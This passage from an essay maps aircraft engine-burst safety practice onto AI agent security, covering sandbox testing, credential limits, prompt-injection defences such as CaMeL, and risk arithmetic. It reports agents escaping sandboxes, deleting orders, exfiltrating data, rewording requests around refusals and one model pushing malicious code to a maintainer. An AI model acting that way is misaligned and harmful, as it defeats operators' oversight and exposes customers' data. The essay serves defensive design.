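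Safety margins are harder to transfer from engines to AI agents. Running a rotor at 120 percent of its maximum speed raises the energy of its parts by 44 percent, and engineers know how that affects the metal. Ability has no comparable unit, so a tester can't choose a model that is 120 percent as capable as the one the shop will deploy. The tester can instead use a stronger model, give it the sandbox's source code or multiply its computing budget. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest treating an environment as effectively secure if an agent has spent, say, $10,000 without compromising it, though they say this is no guarantee. The figure also goes out of date, because the same money buys a more capable attacker each year.

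Repeated tests give better evidence than a single one. Ten passes without a failure, as in the shop's record, show with 95 percent confidence that the sandbox would hold at least 74 percent of the time under the same conditions. Raising that figure to 95 percent would take 59 passes without a failure. At $10,000 each, those tests would cost $590,000, which a sandbox vendor might pay but a small shop would not.

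Even then, copies of one model may all overlook the same flaw, so the tests should use different models, tasks and starting information. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst result alongside the average, since one escape in 59 runs matters more for a sandbox than the 58 runs without an escape.

Formal verification answers the objection most directly. It proves mathematically that a program follows its specification in every possible case. Moon and Varshney applied it to PocketFlow, a small program that connects a model to its tools. They treat the model as a procedure that might return any action the program accepts. The safety policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), where *s* is the program's state before an action *a*, *e* is the action's effect on the outside world and *s′* is the program's state afterwards. The condition must hold at every step for every possible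 *a*.

In their proof, Moon and Varshney first show that a simplified version of the program always satisfies the policy, whatever actions it receives. They then show that every step of the real program matches a step of the simplified one, in a way that preserves safety. Since the two start in matching states, they match after every step, so the real program never produces a forbidden effect. The proof also holds for future models, because a more capable model can choose more cleverly among the available actions but cannot add to them.

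The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the verified program. That is hard to ensure for the shop's agent, because its shell can start other programs whose effects the proof does not cover. An ordinary sandbox has to block those effects, and Moon and Varshney class the evidence for ordinary sandboxes as merely empirical. The policy may also be wrong. Rashidi notes that every enforcement method in the review assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy. If the policy lets the agent delete orders, even a flawless proof will not prevent the deletions.

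Amazon has also verified part of the layer below. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a component of Amazon's cloud service that controls all access to the memory of customers' virtual machines. Amazon's engineers proved that it keeps each machine's private data from being read or changed without authorisation. The proof is about 260,000 lines long, according to *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the abstract of a talk on the work. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, are correct. Tests still have to cover the rest. A component like this could remove much of the doubt about whether an agent can break into a neighbouring machine, but it doesn't control what the agent sends through a connection it is allowed to use.

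None of the four replies restores the fixed limit that physics gives an engine designer. Together they make passing the test meaningful for a known model over a limited time, which may be enough for a coding agent whose sandbox holds only a copy of the shop's code. They are less reassuring if the sandbox holds a powerful credential, because a single undiscovered flaw could expose it, whereas no model, however capable, can steal a credential from a sandbox that does not contain it.

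## Arranging tool access so that an escaped failure does limited harm

Certification does not require an engine casing to stop a third of a broken disc, so aircraft designers plan for a piece that size to escape. Because they cannot control its direction, they choose which parts of the aircraft to put in its possible paths. An operator who gives an AI agent a powerful credential is in a similar position, because a sandbox does not limit what the agent does with access it is supposed to have.

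### Laying out an aircraft for a burst disc

The FAA's circular defines the impact area as the part of the aircraft that fragments are likely to hit. Vital parts are safest outside it. To protect the pilots of a large aeroplane, the cockpit should not lie within 15 degrees of the plane of rotation of any rotor stage that could release fragments, unless a shield protects it.

Many cables and pipes have to cross the impact area, so the designer duplicates them and keeps the copies far enough apart that one fragment cannot cut both. For the controls of the remaining engines, this distance is the largest dimension of a one-third disc fragment, or as close to that as the aircraft allows. The turbine disc in the earlier example has its rim 0.40 m from the axis. If its blades are 10 cm long, the fragment is about 75 cm across, so two control cables should run at least 75 cm apart. Where there isn't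 room for enough separation, existing structure or an added shield can protect a part. The manufacturer generally has to show by testing, or by analysis backed by tests, that the shield and its mountings will hold.

Fuel needs different treatment because a tank is too large to move out of the way. If a tank sits above an engine in the path of the heavier fragments, the designer can leave a dry bay, a section of the wing that holds no fuel. A fragment that passes through the bay releases no fuel onto the hot engine. The designer sizes the bay by tracing the possible paths of fragments through the tank wall and working out where the fuel would run. When the aircraft is standing still, dripping fuel should stay at least 25 cm away from anything that could ignite it.

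An engine's fire extinguisher works by filling a closed compartment, so it may not work if a burst disc has torn the compartment open. Cutting off the fuel may then be the only way to put out a fire. The shut-off valve therefore belongs outside the impact area, and if its controls have to pass through that area, they need duplicates a disc fragment's width apart.

The crash of United Airlines flight 232 shows that redundant systems can fail together when they run too close to each other. On 19 July 1989 the front fan disc in the tail engine of a DC-10 burst at 37,000 feet over Iowa. Three independent hydraulic systems moved the aircraft's control surfaces. According to *No Left Turns* (2008), a case study of the accident, the aircraft could fly on any one of them but had no manual backup. All three failed, so an off-duty instructor on board steered with the throttles of the other two engines.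 The aircraft reached the runway at Sioux City 44 minutes after the burst, descending at 1,620 feet per minute. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the crash and another died a month later.

NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), from the US accident investigator, traces the damage to each system. In the right side of the tail, broken pipes from the first and third systems carried traces of titanium, and the only titanium parts that had come loose in flight were from the fan. Hoses from one of the second system's pumps, mounted on the failed engine, fell onto farmland. The hole beside the third system's cut pipe measured 14 by 6 cm, roughly the size of the base of a fan blade, so a fairly small piece was enough to cut the pipe.

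The three hydraulic systems had separate fluid and reservoirs. But each of the four elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail that raise and lower the nose, was powered by two of them, so pipes from all three ran through the tail, close to the engine. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the airline's inspections, which had missed a fatigue crack in the disc, but also found that the debris exceeded the protection designed into the hydraulics. Under the 1997 circular, a fragment one-third of a disc in size should not disable all the essential hydraulic systems.

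Qantas flight 32 had a better outcome. On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one engine of an Airbus A380 shortly after it left Singapore. Fragments went through the wing, punctured fuel tanks and cut hundreds of wires. Enough systems kept working for the crew to return and land, and none of the 469 people on board was injured. But debris had cut wiring to the neighbouring engine, so the crew could not shut it down after landing. It ran for about three hours, with fuel leaking from the same wing, until firefighters stopped it with foam.

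The aviation list is also unfinished. FAA's *Task 13*, a file from an advisory committee, shows that in 2001 the agency asked for further precautions to fix shortfalls the committee had already identified. Industry then asked to pause lower-priority work, the FAA suspended the task, and the file lists the recommendation as "Not Available".

### Six requirements for tool access

None of these precautions depends on knowing why the disc burst, which makes them attractive for use with AI agents. Applying them to tool access is an analogy, but official guidance recommends many of the same measures for ordinary computer security reasons. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*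 (2026), is not legally binding, and it contains recommendations and invented scenarios but no test results.

The first requirement is a backup that no agent credential can delete, which limits the damage from a destructive command whatever prompted it. If the online shop keeps three copies of its order database in one cloud account, and one administrator password can delete them all, the copies can all be lost at once, like the hydraulic pipes in the DC-10's tail on Flight 232. At least one copy should be in a second account whose credentials never enter any system the agent can reach. This doesn't restrict the agent's work, since no repair job requires deleting backups, but the shop pays for storage and, if it has to restore the database, loses any orders placed since the last copy. A reviewer can try to delete a test backup with every credential the agent could obtain, then restore the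 database and record how long it takes. Backups don't protect against theft, because someone who steals the customer list still has it after the shop restores the database.

Each task should also have its own credential, which expires when the task ends. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". This protects against keys that agents leave behind for others, as happened at OpenAI. Expiry alone would not have prevented that incident, because a stolen signing key can make new credentials. Signing keys also need to be kept out of reach.

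Narrow credentials limit undirected failures too. Rashidi cites a measurement of agents taking harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1 percent, and notes that none of the access-control research in the review addresses such actions. A narrow credential stops one only if it needs a permission the task does not. The main drawbacks are administrative work and jobs that stop halfway when they overrun. To check the arrangement, a reviewer can copy a credential during a test job and try it after the job has ended, then try a live one on a system that belongs to a different task.

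Agents that read should be separate from agents that act, as the joint guidance suggests, so that text from a stranger reaches an agent that cannot change anything. This requirement reduces usefulness more than any other, because an agent that finds a fault cannot fix it immediately, and details may get lost in the handover. The reviewer should list what each credential can read and change, and examine everything that passes between the two agents, because free text in a handover can contain an instruction.

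A staging area is the closest equivalent to a dry bay. The agent changes a copy, and the change reaches the live system only after a check or a delay. Deletion can work the same way, with the database hiding a record at once and erasing it later. The delay has to be sized, as a dry bay is, and it must be longer than the operator takes to notice a mistake. The shop assumed 72 hours for this in its sandbox test, so it might choose a delay of seven days. Seven days would have been far too short for the incidents that companies discovered months later, when only an old backup would have helped.

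Staging deletions takes time and storage, and a shop that has promised to erase a customer's data on request would keep it a week longer. The delay need not slow the agent much. Rashidi describes one system that saves and restores an agent's working state in a few milliseconds. A reviewer should delete a test record using the agent's credential, recover it, and check that the same credential cannot empty the holding area.

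The operator can set spending and rate limits on actions that cannot be undone, such as paying a refund or emailing a customer. If an account can pay out at most *r* in any 24 hours and the operator takes *T* days to notice a failure, the loss is at most *r* × *T*. With a limit of $500 a day and a delay of three days, that is $1,500. The limit has to apply to the whole account, because four agents with separate $500 limits could lose $6,000 in the same period. Testers can try to exceed the limit from one agent and then from several at once. A burst of legitimate work, such as during a busy sale, may also hit the limit and leave customers waiting. A rate limit is little use when a single action does all the harm, as when an agent publishes a password.

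The sixth requirement is that staff can cancel every credential from an account and a machine that the agent has no route to, just as a fuel valve is placed outside the impact area. The services that accept those credentials must also detect the cancellation. In one scenario in the joint guidance, an attacker takes over a component of a support agent, and the agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up. Checking permissions at every request avoids this but adds a small delay, and cancelling access on a false alarm will interrupt real work. To test the arrangement, the reviewer gives an agent administrator rights inside its own sandbox, has staff cut it off without warning, and measures the time until the last service stops accepting its requests. A drill modelled on flight 32 would also disable some of the connections staff use to cancel access, because the engine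 failure on that flight cut wires.

### Designs against hostile text

These requirements limit what an agent can damage. Researchers are separately working on ways to stop an outsider's text from directing the agent.

The simplest proposal, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), is that until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable check. The shop's coding agent has all three, because it reads delivery notes, queries orders and contacts package sites. Meta's example coding agent has the second and third properties, and avoids the first by filtering its inputs by author.

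One advantage of the rule is that a reviewer can apply it from a list of tools. But Meta gives no test results and warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. The rule also would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents looked for a way out without instructions from an outsider.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build such an agent:

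- The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- It fixes its list of tool calls before reading any untrusted data.
- Isolated models each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no.
- A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.
- The agent writes a complete program for the task, and ordinary software runs it.
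- The system removes the user's request from the model's view before the model writes its reply.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" discusses the trade-offs between security and usefulness through ten case studies but does not measure them. In its safest design for a coding agent, a quarantined model reduces outside documentation to a strict format, for instance by limiting method names to 30 characters. The agent then loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

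CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the fourth and fifth patterns and has the most test results. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the shop asks for a summary of the week's delivery complaints to be emailed to the warehouse manager. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the result. The quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. It checks those labels against the shop's policy before every tool call.

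A delivery note that demands the customer list cannot add a second email to this program, but it can still make the summary false. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, confirms that hostile text adds no call but that the plan goes on to use the wrong answer. The protection also depends on the policy. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1 percent of false-data attacks succeeded under CaMeL's normal policies and none succeeded under strict ones, which are harder to write in full.

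An early summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credited CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a common benchmark, at comparable task performance. Later comparisons support the claim about security but not the one about performance. In *Twin Agent* (2026), CaMeL cut the rate of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 41.5 percent to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 61.9 to 30.9 percent. A small part of that drop came from allowing the planning model three attempts instead of ten. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini completed 30 percent of ordinary tasks, less than half the figure for an undefended agent.

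Other designs let the agent complete more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a system that lets the agent choose each step after seeing the last result. It completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with CaMeL's 29. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, while SecureClaw let a small share through. For the shop, the better choice depends on what one successful attack could reach. A few successful attacks may be tolerable if the agent can reach only a read-only copy of the orders, but not if it holds a payment key.

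CaMeL also seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five models with 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This makes sense because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, and stronger models write better code.

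Stronger models also resist more attacks without CaMeL, which complicates the case for using it. In a second benchmark with 949 attacks per model, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL followed none, and Fable 5 followed 1.5 percent. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark may lack strong attacks, since attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded in large-scale tests against every leading model tried. For these models, CaMeL is valuable mainly for its guarantee against attacks that no benchmark contains yet.

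That guarantee covers one agent. The same researchers built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one fetched job applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. Hostile text in the database reached the third agent inside the coordinator's request, and that agent treated it as an instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had worked as designed, but the separation between instructions and data was lost when one agent passed a request to another. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through different channels. Across the five models in the benchmark with 949 attacks, the attack success rate averaged 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with it on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. On the 112 professional tasks, the separate channels lowered completion by another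 3.2 points on average.

CaMeL also checks each tool call separately, so it cannot easily enforce a rule about a whole job, such as requiring the agent to close every support ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends that path to the planning model, which tries again. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

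Reviewers can borrow a test method from *Bounded Agents* (2026) that resembles the FAA's assumption that a burst will happen. In 609 combinations of task and attack, the researchers inserted the attacker's tool call themselves after the agent's first legitimate one, rather than waiting to see whether hostile text would fool the model. The result therefore depends on the permissions around the model and stays relevant if the shop switches to another model.

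### The coding agent before and after

The table applies all this to the shop's agent, with invented figures.

| Access | Before | After | Worst remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Password with write access to live orders | Read-only copy without names or addresses; credential expires after four hours | The agent leaks anonymous order data |
| Corrections to orders | Agent edits or deletes any order | Agent proposes changes; a separate program applies at most 20 in any 24 hours and keeps the old versions for seven days | 60 wrong orders in 72 hours, all recoverable |
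| Payment service | Working key in a settings file | No key and no connection; tests use a simulated service | None by this route |
| Code | Agent publishes straight to the live website | Agent writes to its own branch; a developer reviews and publishes | A developer misses a harmful change |
| Delivery notes | Agent reads the full text | A quarantined model without tools returns a date and one of ten complaint types | Wrong complaint counts |
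| Package downloads | Any website | Listed sites, a separate store for each job and a 5 MB limit on outgoing data; a person approves other sites | 5 MB of code or order data leaves |
| Backups | Same cloud account as the database | Separate account, kept for a year | Loss of orders since the last backup |
| Stopping the agent | Command on the machine that runs it | Staff cancel all credentials from another account | Whatever the agent does before anyone notices |

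In the earlier sandbox test, the agents deleted dummy orders in six of ten runs and sent up to 40 MB to package sites. The new permissions prevent both. The agent can still do most of its job, because it needs the code and the pattern of charges, not the customers' names. But a developer would now have to find any free-text note such as "charged again after I pressed back", which the agent can no longer see and which might have explained the fault in a minute.

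Protection is weakest in the code row, because once a developer publishes the agent's work, it runs on the live website with the website's own permissions, which may include the payment key the agent no longer has. Under the arrangement in the "after" column, protection against that risk depends on the developer's review.

### The case for broad access

People use agents so that they do not have to plan every step, and a tightly restricted agent may be little better than an ordinary script. The completion rates for CaMeL give this objection some support, as does *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks. Attackers exploit the same freedom that makes an agent useful. On banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9 percent when the user specified the task fully.

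Much of the access in the before column, however, is not needed for the job. Repairing billing code does not require a live payment key or the power to delete backups. Removing these leaves the agent just as useful and prevents the largest losses. Staging, expiry and rate limits mostly add delay. Only the split between reading and writing takes away something the agent could otherwise do well. An agent can also have broad access at different times instead of all at once. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without private data, then permanently loses outside communication before it opens internal systems.

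Some jobs are hard to restrict in this way. If the order system fails at midnight, an agent that repairs it may need to read logs full of strangers' text and change live data within minutes. The operator has to accept a larger possible loss or keep a person in charge. The joint guidance would rule the job out, since it advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice for individuals on 11 August, after an incident with an agent. Taken literally, the advice would keep the shop's agent away from live customer records. That is stricter than many operators will accept, but the arrangement in the after column comes close to it with modest drawbacks.

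### Why approving every action is weak protection

The shop could instead leave the broad access in place and ask a person to approve each action. At 30 commands a minute, the agent would make 1,800 requests an hour, which would take a reviewer five hours to read at ten seconds each. The reviewer would have to slow the agent to a fifth of its speed or approve some requests without reading them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its own rule can fail. Neither measures how often this happens. Rashidi's review cites some indirect evidence from a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent systems. Users in those reports routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant interruptions for approval. The reports show why people turn approval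 off, but they can't show how often it works because they come from cases that went wrong.

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a harmful request, because a harmful change to a file can look like any other change and the command on the screen does not show its later effects. An agent looking for a way around a refusal can also reword its request and try again. If a reviewer refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of seven is approved is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent. Suspending the agent after its first refusal would reduce this to 10 percent. Similarly, the joint guidance tells operators to prioritize investigating actions that a reviewer has denied.

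Requiring approval can work when requests are rare and the reviewer knows the subject. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code in July 2026 was reviewing one contribution to a familiar project. A few weeks earlier, however, on-call staff at OpenAI looked at a suspicious test run and saw no need to stop it.

The joint guidance reserves human approval for actions where an error could do serious damage, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. It also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should choose those actions. Under the shop's new permissions, a four-hour job might need approval for two unlisted websites and one code change. The old arrangement, at full speed, would have produced 7,200 requests in the same time. With only three requests to review, a developer can spend half an hour on the code change,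 which is most likely to matter.

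## Calculating the risk that remains

Even after designers have moved, duplicated and shielded everything they can, a fragment of a burst engine disc may still destroy the aircraft if it flies in an unlucky direction. The FAA has them calculate the hazard ratio, which is the chance that a fragment causes a catastrophe once it has left the engine. An operator can do a similar calculation for an AI agent that makes random mistakes, but the method fails for an agent that searches for a way past the safeguards.

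### The FAA's targets

| Debris | Highest chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One-third disc fragment | 1 in 20 |
| Intermediate fragment | 1 in 40 |
| Three one-third disc fragments damaging duplicated systems | 1 in 10 |

The last row applies to a duplicated system, such as the hydraulics, only if every duplicate has some part no farther from the engine's centreline than the diameter of the largest bladed rotor. The FAA does not ask for a hazard ratio for fan blade fragments or small fragments.

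The FAA took these numbers from a review of transport aircraft whose designers had already used practical precautions. The numbers therefore reflect good practice, not a level of risk that the public has agreed to accept. The FAA calls them design goals that "should not be treated as absolute targets", and concedes that an aircraft's size or layout may make one of them unachievable. It expects manufacturers to take the precautions as well as achieve a good ratio, so a good ratio does not excuse them from the precautions.

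Each target is an average over every rotor stage on every engine during a typical flight. A single stage may have up to twice the target risk, which is 1 in 10 for a one-third disc fragment. Suppose an engine has ten stages, nine with a hazard ratio of 0.03 and one with 0.12. The average is 0.039, which meets the target of 0.05, but the tenth stage exceeds the single-stage limit of 0.10, so the designer has to change something. The FAA is concerned about a fault that makes the same stage burst on one aircraft after another. If that were the worst stage, the average would understate the risk.

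A rough check against the service record shows that the 1 in 20 target is at least of the right order of magnitude. Of the 85 to 89 disc failures the industry committee counted, six led to a death or the loss of the aircraft, which is about 7 percent, or 1 in 14. With so few events, the underlying share could be anything from about 3 to 14 percent, and many of the aircraft were older than the circular.

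### From an angle to a probability

The designer starts with a drawing of the aircraft in the plane of each rotor stage, with every vital cable, pipe and wire marked on it. A disc fragment spins as it flies, so it sweeps a path as wide as its longest reach on both sides. The designer counts any part that this path touches as destroyed. Every direction around the shaft is equally likely, so if the fragment hits a part at any angle within a window of Φ degrees, the chance of a hit is

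P = Φ / 360

In the FAA's example, a third of a fan disc from the right engine cuts the right rudder cables at every angle from 221 to 240 degrees. That 19-degree window gives a probability of 0.053, slightly over 1 in 20. Losing those cables need not be catastrophic if the left ones still work. The designer therefore charts the windows for all the parts together and looks for angles at which one fragment would destroy a dangerous combination. One such combination in the circular is the left elevator cable plus the second and third hydraulic systems.

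Suppose the chart shows an 18-degree window in which a fragment would destroy such a combination. The chance that a fragment flies into that window is 18/360 = 0.05, which equals the target.

Two refinements can lower this chance. The first accounts for how far fragments spread forward and backward. The FAA permits an alternative failure model that replaces both the one-third disc fragment and the intermediate fragment with a single one-third disc piece, which spreads by 5 degrees each way. If the vital parts lie within only one of those 10 degrees, the chance falls to 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005. The second applies if the damage would be catastrophic only between the speed at which the crew must continue the take-off and the first reduction in power. About 20 percent of uncontained failures happen in that period, so the chance falls to 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

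Some damage is only sometimes fatal. EASA's matching guidance gives typical values for the chance that a total loss of thrust will be catastrophic: 100 percent just after take-off, 40 percent during the climb, descent or approach, and 20 percent in cruise. Weighting these by the share of failures in each phase gives 0.336. An 18-degree window is 0.05 of a full circle, so one in which the aircraft would lose all its thrust contributes 0.05 × 0.336, or about 0.017. The designer adds up the contributions of the windows for each stage, then averages the totals across stages and engines.

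The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as fatal. The FAA acknowledges that this involves subjective judgement and asks manufacturers to write down their assumptions. In some past analyses, manufacturers assumed that a fragment entering a fuel tank in flight would not make the tank explode.

### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

Under the aviation rules, damage such as a wrecked engine and a punctured wing is acceptable if the aircraft can continue to fly and land safely. The aircraft may handle badly, and the crew may have to use emergency procedures and work much harder than usual, but they must be able to land it "without exceptional pilot skill or strength".

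An agent's operator could ask the equivalent question of whether the organisation could keep working after the failure and recover with its ordinary staff and backups. To be usable, this test needs numbers and an extra condition for outsiders, who never agreed to take the risk. The thresholds below are invented for the online shop whose coding agent repairs billing software.

| Harm | Serious | Catastrophe |
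|---|---|---|
| Orders | The shop loses up to a day's orders | It permanently loses more than a day's orders |
| Money | Up to $10,000 | More than $10,000 |
| Customer data | Anonymous order data leaks | Names, addresses or payment details leak |
| Other organisations | Unwanted requests that do no damage | The agent enters their systems without permission |
| Control | Staff cancel every credential within an hour | A credential still works after an hour |

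The shop should fix these thresholds before it counts any routes. Suppose 3 of the agent's 60 routes lead to a catastrophe under this definition, and 6 more could leak anonymous order data. Moving anonymous data into the right-hand column would raise the share from 3 in 60 to 9 in 60, three times the aviation target. A manager who had already seen both results could easily find reasons to keep anonymous data out of that column.

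*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar rule for certifying AI systems. A public authority would set the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system, because that rate cannot come from the developer or from the system's behaviour. The shop has no such authority, but its managers could at least sign and date the table before the engineers begin.

A definition can also be too broad. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classed a tool as high-risk if it could do something irreversible or leak data. For two of the three sets of test tasks, two people with security training sorted the tools into reading, writing, sending data out and running programs, and the researchers counted everything except reading as high-risk. The two people agreed well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but about 39 percent of all the tools counted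 as high-risk. A definition that broad suits research on reducing permissions. For the shop, a definition that made every correction to an order a potential catastrophe would rule out the whole job.

### The same calculation for an agent

Once catastrophe is defined, the shop can imitate the engine calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has 60 routes and 3 of them lead to a catastrophe. If an undirected failure is equally likely to follow any route, the hazard ratio is 3/60, or 1 in 20.

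The three-fragment case has a counterpart too. Suppose three independent failures happen at once and the shop has two backups, each exposed to a different 6 of the 60 routes. One failure misses the first backup with a chance of 54/60 = 0.9, and misses both with a chance of 48/60 = 0.8. After three failures:

- the first backup survives with a chance of 0.9³ = 0.729, and so does the second
- both survive with a chance of 0.8³ = 0.512
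- at least one survives with a chance of 0.729 + 0.729 − 0.512 = 0.946

The chance of losing both is therefore 1 − 2(0.9³) + 0.8³ = 0.054. This is inside the aviation target of 1 in 10.

Both figures assume that every outcome is "equally likely", and the shop should check that assumption before trusting either one. It is sound for the angles of a spinning disc, which has no preferred direction, but there is no similar reason to treat an agent's routes as equally likely. If the three dangerous routes carry 30 percent of the agent's calls, and mistakes are spread evenly over calls, the hazard ratio is 0.30 rather than 0.05.

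Counting routes equally also means the ratio can fall without the agent becoming safer. An operator who gave the agent 540 more harmless routes, such as read-only access to 540 public web pages, would cut the ratio from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200 while leaving the three dangerous routes unchanged. Weighting each route by how often the agent uses it removes most of this effect. Levy and Perl use a similar weighting, multiplying the failure rate under each condition by how often the system meets that condition. The shop can take its weights from the agent's logs, although these will provide little information about routes the agent has never used.

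### When the agent chooses the route

In a directed failure, the agent can keep trying routes until one succeeds. Suppose it goes through the 60 routes in random order without repeating any. With three dangerous routes among them, the chance that it has found at least one after *m* tries is

1 − [(60 − *m*)(59 − *m*)(58 − *m*)] / (60 × 59 × 58)

| Routes tried | With 3 dangerous routes | With 1 dangerous route |
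|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 43% | 17% |
| 30 | 88% | 50% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

At 30 commands a minute and one command per try, the agent would try all 60 routes in two minutes. This assumes it searches blindly, whereas a real agent reads file names and documentation and will usually find a dangerous route sooner. Removing two of the three dangerous routes slows the search, but the agent would still eventually find the third. The chance of catastrophe therefore approaches 1 if the agent has a usable route and enough time.

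Researchers who study terrorism had this argument long before AI agents existed. Probabilistic risk assessment, which includes the hazard ratio, was developed for engineered systems, and some analysts wanted to use it for attacks as well. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that this is unjustified in general, because attackers look into their options before they choose one. Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* quotes another researcher, Parnell, who found that treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can rank the risks differently and may underestimate them. The objection depends only on the attacker's search through its options, so it also applies to an AI agent that searches for a way to finish its work.

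Brown and Cox add that a defender's estimate of where an attack will come can be worse than a random guess if the attacker uses it. An agent could use the estimate only if it could read it, which is a good reason to keep the agent from reading the shop's risk analysis.

Aviation regulators use a different method when somebody may have chosen the target. A security rule requires designers of aircraft with more than 60 passenger seats or a take-off weight above about 45 tonnes to protect against a bomb on board. FAA's *Survivability of Systems* (2008) explains that they must keep redundant systems a minimum distance apart, except where this is impracticable. RisingUp's copy of the regulation gives the distance as the diameter of a sphere, which need not exceed 1.54 metres. One explosion of that size should not destroy both systems wherever the bomber places the bomb, so the designer does not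 work out what share of the possible positions would be fatal.

The same reasoning gives a replacement for the hazard ratio. Let *c* be 1 for a route that leads to a catastrophe and 0 for one that does not, and let *w* be the share of failures that follow that route. For undirected failures, the hazard ratio is the sum of *w* × *c* over all the routes. In a directed failure, the agent chooses the route, and in the worst case it always chooses one where *c* is 1, if one is available. The replacement is therefore the largest *c* among the routes the agent can use, which is either 0 or 1. A designer cannot aim for a value in between, so the result must be 0, which means that none of those routes may lead to a catastrophe.

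### Chains of routes

That rule is still too weak, because one route may lead to another. In the Hugging Face intrusion, none of the routes the agents started with led to the damage on its own. The full rule is that no route, and no chain of routes the agent can assemble, may lead to a catastrophe.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how such chains hide. An agent may have no permission to delete a backup but may still be able to use a service that creates credentials, and one of those credentials may allow the deletion. A list of the tools in the agent's instructions would not include this path. A reviewer can look for chains as follows:

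1. List the agent's routes, including any credentials in files it can read and any services that will act on its behalf.
2. Add every tool, credential and connection that it could obtain by using those routes.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing new appears.
4. Compare everything on the list with the definition of catastrophe.

A reviewer who assumes that a strong agent can take over any software it can contact must also list the credentials and connections of every connected service.

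The shop's improved arrangement fails this check, because any harmful code that a developer misses and publishes runs with the live website's payment key and access to customers' details. The developer's review is a real obstacle, but Mythos 5 has already tried to talk a maintainer into accepting malicious code, so the reviewer should count this as a chain that an agent might complete.

The shop has two ways to keep this route from leading to a catastrophe. It can have the payment service cap daily refunds, which leaves the route open but keeps the loss under the $10,000 threshold. A cap doesn't protect names and addresses, because a single leak is enough to cause a catastrophe. For those, the shop would have to run the billing code as a separate service with access only to order numbers and amounts. If it can't do that, it is relying on the developer's review alone and should record this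 as an exception.

A rule this strict would exclude some useful agents, and the bomb rule allows for the same problem by exempting impracticable cases. But the rule for agents forbids only catastrophes, and limits on spending, speed and data can keep the possible damage from many routes below that level. The hazard ratio is still useful for the remaining smaller harms, as long as the failures are accidental. For instance, it can show whether a new layout exposes fewer orders to a mistyped command.

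The search for chains can also miss some. Luo and colleagues automated the search for agents that had been given more tools than they needed. Their software links two tools if one produces the kind of data the other requires, or if a value from one appeared in the other during trial runs. It then finds the starting tool from which an attacker could reach the most high-risk tools. They measure damage as the share of all high-risk tools reachable from that tool.

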